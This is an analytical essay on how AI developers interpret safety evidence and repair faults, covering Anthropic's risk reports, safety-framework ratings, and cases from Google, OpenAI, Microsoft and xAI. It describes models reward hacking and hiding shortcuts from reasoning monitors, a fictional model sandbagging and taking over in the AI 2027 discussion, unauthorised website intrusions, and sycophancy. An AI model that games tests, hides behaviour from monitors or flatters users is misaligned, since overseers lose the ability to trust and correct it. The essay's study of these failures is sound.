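In May, METR published a review of how Anthropic's February risk report used the survey. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up but "was clearly answering something different". According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an accurate summary would have been that one person gave no direct answer and fifteen put the chance below 50 per cent. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

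Anthropic had a fair reason to follow up, because several of the five had given answers that seemed to conflict, for example that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't manage a week-long task even with help. METR had no reason to think that anyone had strongly pressured them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, like the staff in the earlier example who check only the alarms. If some of the other eleven had also misread the question, their mistakes stayed in the count.

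The survey's design also favoured a reassuring result. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 per cent, so the result would still have been 0 of 16 if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40 per cent. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to rule the next level of safeguards in or out, and the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this one deliberately included others. Anthropic argued that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but conceded that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well.

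Anthropic published the original 11–3–2 split and called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also disclosed a result that weakened this case. On a task of speeding up computer code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold improvement with the usual scaffold and a 427-fold improvement with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold improvement would take a human expert about 40 hours. It attributed the gap between the two scaffolds to its tools, which it said might be holding back the model's abilities. Because of these doubts, it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it would have had to do for a model over the threshold.

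METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it based that view partly on its own tests and the model's months of public use, and it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

By August, Anthropic had a new test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the causes of technical problems that the company's staff had already solved. It excludes problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic thought a score of 85 per cent would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. An unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic had also changed the question from whether a model could replace one entry-level researcher to whether it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers.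 Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He was more worried about the reworded threshold for new biological weapons, which covers only models that substitute for scarce human experts.

### How much the safety frameworks leave open

A precise safety framework would restrict these choices in advance. SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, has tried to measure how precise the frameworks are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

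Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would score 51 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of every rival |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
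| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Wishful readings are easiest in risk analysis, where a company states how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most attached phrases like "may consider" to serious steps such as a pause. Even the companies' best practices combined would score only 28 per cent on risk analysis, so some of the vagueness is probably due to the science being young. That is a weaker excuse in governance, where companies could reach 75 per cent by copying one another.

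The ratings have limits that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They cover written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. A framework earns credit for containing a commitment, whether or not it is a good one, and the scoring involves subjective judgement. The criteria follow a model of risk management that one of the co-authors had helped write, and someone who preferred flexible rules would choose different criteria. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its score applies to an older version.

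### When survived anomalies become normal

Standards can also slip without anyone rewriting them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. They were not designed to erode, but hot gas damaged them on several flights. After each safe landing, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and kept the shuttle flying, and they came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people followed the rules and believed their own analysis.

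The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticised NASA's reasoning about the shuttle's O-rings in an appendix to the commission's report. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so once one did, there was no safety factor. Nobody understood the cause well enough to predict how deep the next erosion would be.

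A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth mission, after 24 safe landings. By the rule of three, 24 successes without a failure can't exclude a failure rate of about 12 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The same normalisation could happen at AI developers, because they release a new model every few months and compare it with the last one. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on speeding up code, the model used solutions that the task explicitly prohibited. Opus 4.6 did so consistently in two parts of the same test. Anthropic disclosed the behaviour both times and judged that the flaws it had found in this group of tests didn't affect its overall picture of the model. Two disclosures don't prove normalisation. Proving it would require knowing whether anyone at Anthropic had tried to remove the behaviour in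 between, and whether a third occurrence would have delayed a release.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that tested the model and to analyse the results. The company saw no significant risk in this, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. But some of the results behind that finding could have come through software that the model had helped to debug, which weakens the argument. Anthropic itself warned that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand. If nothing visibly goes wrong, the practice will be easier to defend for the next model.

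### Why safety cases invite confirmation bias

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, so its writer knows the conclusion before starting. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. She wanted engineers to try to show how a system could be unsafe.

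In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. He found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

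Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that safety cases for AI could become paper safety too. They argue that many of the proposed cases are made after development and rest on the developer having found nothing wrong with the finished model. Aerospace engineers instead argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and they use flight tests as one part of the evidence. The strength of a case based on finding nothing wrong depends heavily on how hard people looked, and a company near its launch date has a reason to end the search early.

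One remedy is to have somebody argue the opposite. For Opus 4.6, that person could have pointed out that the model had passed the 0.6 mark and achieved the 427-fold improvement, and that five of 16 colleagues had at first thought it could soon replace a researcher. The team arguing for release would then have had to answer those points together instead of explaining each one away separately. It could have replied that the model still failed at real tasks that entry-level researchers find easy. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team plays a similar role by reviewing the testers' report before the chief executive and another officer decide.

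Some AI researchers propose writing the opposing argument as a "risk case" to be read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Their objection concerns the document more than the practice of arguing both sides. The experiments in which people listed the weaknesses of their own case had mixed results, but give that practice some support.

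### Opposite conclusions in August 2026

In August 2026 the two leading developers seemed to interpret similar dangers in opposite ways. On 7 August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A week later, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report arguing that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. An obvious suspicion is that wishful thinking shaped how one of the companies read its evidence.

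But the companies were answering different questions.

| | OpenAI, 7 August | Anthropic, 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Might Astra have Critical hacking abilities? | How likely are current models to cause a catastrophe, given the safeguards? |
| Evidence | Several days of internal tests, and experts' assessments | Tests, monitoring and experience up to mid-July |
| Answer | "Cannot rule out" | Risk from misaligned models is low, up from very low |
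| Response | Slowed Astra's development | No broad slowdown, but no plan to release Model 2 |

A model can have a dangerous ability but still pose a low risk, because safeguards can keep that ability from causing harm. Both answers could therefore be right, even for the same model. The companies were also judging different models, and Anthropic did not treat hacking as one of the main threats in its report.

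Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses differed less than the headlines suggested. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped some hacking tests after three incidents it disclosed in July, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after announcing its slowdown.

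The companies' incentives don't show which of them was biased either. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so both stood to lose from delay. But OpenAI also had something to gain from delay. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk. It also admitted it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

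Anthropic's argument still had a weak point. Anthropic started from the claim that its models probably can't carry out complex harmful plans without revealing them in their written reasoning or actions, and it conceded that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. It then relied on monitoring to notice trouble. Mowshowitz replied that in one evaluation Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. He thought the overall risk was at least low and perhaps medium. His objection is serious, but it doesn't show dishonesty, since an honest team can also overrate its monitors.

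Evidence of bias would have to show that a company treated welcome and unwelcome results differently. Investigators could run both companies' models through the same tests, then give the anonymized results to experts from each company and see whether they judged their own model more favorably. They could check whether each company fixed its thresholds before or after seeing the scores. They could also count how many alarming and how many reassuring results each company rechecked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

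Another test is the direction of later corrections, since honest mistakes should sometimes overstate the risk and sometimes understate it. METR expected Anthropic to correct two statements about the staff survey, both of which had made Opus 4.6 look less capable than the answers justified. In August Anthropic also retrospectively raised its February estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that, for eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations.

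All three corrections went the same way. Even if they were independent, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in eight, compared with about one time in a thousand for ten corrections. Critics also search harder for understated risks than for overstated ones, which would make corrections one-sided even at an unbiased company. An auditor could avoid that problem by rechecking a random sample of a company's results, both reassuring and alarming.

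## Cosmetic fixes and root-cause repairs

Once a developer accepts that an alarm is real, it has to decide what to change. Containment stops the harm before the fault is repaired. Staff might switch off a feature, cut off the model's access to a system or restore an older version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. A cosmetic fix removes the visible sign of a fault but leaves its cause in place. A root-cause repair removes the cause, which also makes untested forms of the fault rarer.

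Containment usually comes first, whether the fix that follows is cosmetic or addresses the root cause. It becomes a problem only if the company treats it as the repair and resumes normal work.

### Three tests, applied to an invented fault

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that looks after office computers. A customer discovers that the assistant reported a failed backup as successful. Staff find that it does this in 8 per cent of backup jobs. The cause, which they don't yet know, is that the grader used in training read only the model's final message and gave full marks to any message that reported success.

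The company switches off the backup feature, which contains the fault. It could then train the model on a few hundred failed backups, each paired with an honest report. Or it could trace the fault to the grader, make the grader check whether the work was done, and retrain the model. Three tests help to tell which of these is a root-cause repair:

1. Does the developer know the cause? A good explanation predicts something new. If the grader rewarded any claim of success, the assistant should also be claiming to have sent emails that it never sent.
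2. Do unseen variants of the fault also become rarer? Testers who took no part in the repair try the assistant on emails, software updates and other jobs that the new training didn't cover.
3. Does the repair last under further training? Developers keep training their models, and an uncorrected grader would go on rewarding false reports.

The table gives invented results for the two approaches.

| Share of jobs with a false report | Before | After training on backup examples | After correcting the grader |
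|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Other jobs | 8% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Backups, after another month of training | – | 5% | 0.5% |

If backups make up a tenth of the assistant's work, the cosmetic fix lowers the overall rate of false reports only from 8 to about 6.8 per cent, while correcting the grader lowers it to about 0.6 per cent. The cosmetic fix still looks better than correcting the grader on the measure that first revealed the problem.

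The tests can give conflicting results. Engineers sometimes find a change that makes every variant of a failure rarer without understanding why, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Such a repair probably deserves more trust than one with a persuasive explanation but no effect on how common the variants are. The test with unseen variants is the hardest to pass by accident, provided the people making the repair never see them. Once they train the model on a variant, they can no longer use that variant to check whether the repair works beyond the training examples.

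### Why pressure favours the quick fix

Training on a few hundred examples might take two days, while finding and fixing the grader might take thirty. If each day without the product costs the company $5 million, the better repair costs an extra $140 million.

Suppose the cosmetic fix leaves the chance of a later accident 20 percentage points higher, and that the accident would do $1 billion of damage, a quarter of which the company would pay. The extra risk then costs the company $50 million on average, so it saves money by choosing the cosmetic fix. But the total expected damage from that risk is $200 million, more than the repair would have cost.

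A cosmetic fix also targets the measure that revealed the problem, and managers are likely to use the same measure to decide when to resume. The fall from 8 to 0.2 per cent is real, so a team that wants to resume can sincerely take it as proof that the problem is fixed.

A delay hurts the company immediately, but a poor repair may not fail until months later. By then the company may have released another model, and the false reports may concern invoices instead of backups, so staff may record them as a new fault. If the company never connects the two incidents, it won't learn that its first repair failed.

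### Training a model not to show the fault

Engineers can often repair ordinary software by finding the faulty line and rewriting it, but a trained model has no such line. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) explain that developers can write down how a model should behave and train it to do so, but can only infer from its behaviour whether the training worked. If developers then repair the model by training against a particular behaviour, they may lose the evidence they were relying on.

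Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing a program that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes half the time, so it earns 0.5 points on average. The model can also take a shortcut, such as adding code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The shortcut passes nine times in ten, so it earns 0.9 points on average. The developer notices that the model often mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning, so it deducts 0.6 points whenever the reasoning mentions it.

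| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.3 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 |

Under reinforcement learning, this penalty favours shortcuts that the model doesn't mention over honest work. Some of the model's attempts happen to take a shortcut and leave it out of the reasoning. Those attempts score well, so training makes them more common, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

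A penalty based on the finished program would work better, because leaving a shortcut unmentioned wouldn't avoid it. If inspectors catch a fraction *d* of shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.9 − 0.6*d* on average, and honest work scores higher once *d* is above two-thirds. Writing tests that the shortcut can't pass would remove the reward for taking it.

Google found this pattern in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used hacking-related terms, fell by 61 per cent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent.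 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model did not mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone tracking the hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

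When Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a comparable run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding them. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it to make any production model. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning had become a less reliable guide but not a useless one.

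OpenAI had reported a similar result in March 2025. Its researchers had caught a model cheating partly because it wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When they penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating, but less openly. Google cited its own result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Keeping a monitor out of training only partly protects its reliability, because engineers can still make it less reliable by using it to choose between repairs. If they try 20 useless repairs, each with a 5 per cent chance of silencing the monitor by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to work. To confirm that a repair works, they need a second check that they did not use to choose it.

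### The decision in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* imagines a company that has to choose between a cosmetic fix and a root-cause repair under heavy pressure. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses a model called Agent-4 to do most of its AI research. In September 2027 it finds warning signs, each of which could have an innocent explanation. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when testers add random noise to its workings, which suggests that it had been holding back. Probes also detect internal activity related to deception and AI takeover while it does unrelated work.

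In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes what the scenario calls "some quick fixes", and the warning signs go away. But the fixes fail. Agent-4 becomes more careful and designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the successor eventually takes over and kills everyone.

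OpenBrain's mistake was to treat the disappearance of the signs as evidence that the repair had worked. Suppose its leaders thought beforehand that the quick fixes had a 30 per cent chance of working. If they worked, the signs would certainly vanish. If they failed, the signs would still vanish 90 per cent of the time, because the retraining had targeted them. When the signs vanish, the chance that the fixes worked rises only to

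0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 32%.

If a failed fix would pass an independent check only 10 per cent of the time, a clean result would raise the chance that the fix worked to 81 per cent.

In the scenario's other ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain first contains Agent-4 by cutting off the shared memory its copies use to communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of the model and catch them contradicting one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding its research on how to read a model's internal workings, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

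The replacement, Safer-1, is trained in much the same way and so has much the same bad goals, but it reasons in English that people can read. Only the next model, Safer-2, gets a training method that deals with the cause of those goals. Safer-1 speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead.

The scenario shows how such a decision could go wrong, but not how likely that is. Its writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they stress that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. The story depends on several assumptions, and events in 2026 bear on most of them:

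- AI speeds up research so much that a two-month lead matters enormously. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75 per cent in July. By November, experts were saying that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, as Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported. The assumption may be early, but it has become more plausible.
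- One company leads, and its closest rival is Chinese. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the group behind the original scenario, observed that several companies were competing for the lead, and imagined two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that American developers were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The pressure from other American companies is therefore probably stronger than in the scenario, and the pressure from China weaker.
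- The people in charge choose speed when the evidence is ambiguous. *AI 2027* adds that they stand to lose power if they slow down. OpenAI did the opposite when it slowed its work on Astra in August 2026. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay.
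- The model deliberately hides its goals. The Google result supports a weaker claim, that training can remove a sign and leave the behaviour. It doesn't show a model plotting against its developer.
- A real repair is possible within months. The scenario's hopeful ending needs this, but one of its writers doubts it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

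The delays of 2026 are evidence against the assumption that companies always choose speed, but those companies faced a much easier choice than OpenBrain did. Lifland reported that, in his group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. OpenBrain's safety team wanted the company to give up its best researcher for an unknown period, a choice no company is known to have faced.

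### When patching is good engineering

Quick fixes are often better than much of this suggests. Software companies routinely patch individual faults, and they would be reckless to leave a known security hole open while they studied how it got there. If a fault harms 50 people a day, containing it on the first day instead of waiting 30 days for a full repair spares about 1,450 people. A developer may also be unable to find the cause with present methods. If it always had to find the cause before resuming, a minor fault could keep a useful product off the market for years.

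Supporters of iterative deployment (releasing a model in stages and correcting faults as they appear) also argue that real use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test of 6,000 runs has only about a 6 per cent chance of revealing it, but a service with a million uses a day will produce about ten cases on the first day. Users also try things that testers never thought of. Each failure gives investigators another clue to the cause, so a series of patches can lead to a root-cause repair.

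Like staged release, this defence applies only to faults whose damage is limited and can be undone. It also depends on someone noticing when a patch fails. A customer who loses a backup will probably complain, but nobody outside the company will complain about a shortcut that the model no longer mentions. Patches that make faults harder to see therefore undermine the feedback that iterative deployment relies on. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some monitors and test cases away from the people and the training that produce the patch.

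Patching also works better when a few variants cause most of the harm. Ten patches will prevent most of the harm if ten kinds of request cause 90 per cent of it, but they will hardly matter if thousands of kinds each cause a little, because a determined attacker will look for one that still works. A developer can tell which case applies by counting how often the same kind of fault returns in a new form.

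The search for the cause has to continue after the product returns to service. Commercial pressure to end the search is strongest then, because the urgency has passed, customers are satisfied and the investigators could be working on the next model. A company could guard against this by recording the patch as temporary, naming someone to find the cause and setting a date on which the patch expires unless testers have shown that it also works on unseen variants of the failure.

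## Chatbot failures and how companies repaired them

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each had to restrict or withdraw a chatbot feature between 2023 and 2026 after it misbehaved in public. They usually acted within days or weeks, but outsiders rarely saw the tests that would show whether the companies had also removed the cause.

### Bing's hostile replies

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot that used OpenAI's technology, and presented it as a reinvention of search (Microsoft, 2023). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that the chatbot made threats in long conversations and told one of the newspaper's columnists that it loved him. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* added that it could turn aggressive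 or get stuck in loops. How much Microsoft knew about these faults before the launch is unclear.

Around 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day. It also added filters that cut the chatbot off if a user encouraged it to discuss its opinions or feelings. Willison, a software developer who followed the episode on his blog, noted that Microsoft began loosening the limits within about a week and soon allowed 100 messages a day. Microsoft raised the limit per conversation to six, said it intended to raise it further, and added a counter showing users how close they were to the limit.

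The cap on conversation length contained the fault by keeping users out of the long conversations where it appeared, but didn't change how the model behaved in them. The filters were cosmetic because they blocked talk about feelings without changing whatever made the model produce it. Microsoft may have improved the model before it loosened the limits. To show that, it would have had to rerun conversations as long as the original ones and report how often the hostility returned. Without such results, it is unclear from the public record whether Microsoft repaired the cause or accepted more risk.

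The evidence about commercial motives is also limited. The cap restricted a product that millions of people had signed up to try, so Microsoft had an obvious reason to loosen it. In May, Microsoft (2023) wrote that learning from real-world testing in the preview had been critical to its success and its "ability to expand the experience to more users". Releasing early served both testing and growth, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

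### What OpenAI knew before the GPT-4o update

Much more is known about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the company published two post-mortems and many employees spoke to reporters. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

Sycophancy was a known risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a researcher had described it in 2021 and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company's pre-launch checks did not test for it. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also received puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

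For the April update, engineers made many versions of the model and gave the most promising ones to small groups of users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH. Four employees said that users were also more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off.

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI's second post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results, but if it did, OpenAI understated what it knew.

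The accounts agree that OpenAI went ahead because it gave more weight to good test scores and good results from users than to the testers' subjective doubts. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April, and complaints began immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the version from late March, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

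### How user approval rewarded flattery

OpenAI said in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that several reward signals score each answer during reinforcement learning, for example on whether it is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

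A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total score, the two answers earn

honest: 0.8 − 0.2*w*  
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once *w* is above 0.4. Suppose engineers test three changes separately, and each raises *w* from 0 to 0.15. The honest answer still scores higher in every test. But if the company combines the changes and *w* reaches 0.45, the flattering answer scores 0.735 and the honest one 0.71. OpenAI similarly found that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have caused the problem.

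The user trial was a poor check because it measured almost the same thing as the new training signal. People who like flattery will give it a thumbs-up and will also prefer the flattering model in a trial. The testers' doubts were one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on users' immediate approval.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to value that approval. By April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company. According to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, people involved in training said that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. They also said that staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users. This doesn't prove that anyone knowingly traded safety for growth, because staff could have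 believed that people return to a chatbot because it is useful, as OpenAI still argues.

### From the rollback to the model's retirement

The rollback only partly contained the sycophancy. Altman said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company kept this version because it didn't want to lose the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. This case provides direct evidence that a company accepted some of a known fault to keep a better product.

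OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. These changes address why the fault got past the company's checks, but they don't by themselves make a model less sycophantic.

By November 2025, The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April, sued OpenAI on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that the company published a list of planned safeguards the same day. OpenAI admitted that its existing safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

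OpenAI's most substantial repair was to replace GPT-4o as the default model in August with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found it much better in simulated crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

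By the three tests for repairs, GPT-5 was probably a partial root-cause repair. OpenAI had a plausible explanation of the fault, and outsiders found improvements in cases they had designed themselves. But OpenAI hasn't shown publicly how much of the improvement came from correcting the reward signals, and the remaining faults appeared in the long conversations where users had come to harm.

The third test, whether a repair lasts, is harder to apply because the incentive to flatter users remained. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He said the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman also announced that ChatGPT could again act more like a friend, saying the company had mitigated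 the serious mental health problems.

Users also delayed the removal of GPT-4o itself. OpenAI tried to retire it when GPT-5 came out, but so many people objected that the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that newer models had improved and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. To Vima reported that officials also said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

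Retiring the faulty model was another form of containment, because it removed the model from ChatGPT without repairing it. Outside developers could still use some of the retired models through OpenAI's programming interface, where the company announced no changes at the time.

The lawsuits continued after OpenAI withdrew the model. In early February a California judge consolidated 13 cases involving suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Eight state attorneys general sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the states cited sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. Families were still pursuing their claims in a San Francisco court in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). These are allegations, and users who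 were already unwell may have sought out the chatbot more. But the cases could reveal internal messages showing what OpenAI knew and when.

### Grok's instructions and antisemitic posts

xAI's Grok, which answers users on Musk's social network X, failed repeatedly in 2025. On 14 May it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" into replies on unrelated subjects. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

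xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that whoever made the change had got around an existing review process.

If xAI's account is right, restoring the prompt removed the immediate cause. The deeper cause was that one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone checking. xAI had evidence of that weakness in February, yet a similar failure followed in May. The new checks were meant to fix the deeper cause, but they covered only one way of changing Grok's instructions.

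Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update on the night of 7 July accidentally added old instructions to Grok's current ones, and that they remained active for 16 hours. xAI paused Grok's replies, removed the old code and reorganised the system. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked what testing xAI did before an update and brought up the checks it had promised in May.

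The cause of the July failure is still disputed, partly because Musk gave different explanations:

- **The code update.** If xAI was right that old instructions caused the posts, deleting them should have solved most of the problem.
- **Obedience to users.** On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If so, users could still provoke it after xAI deleted the code.
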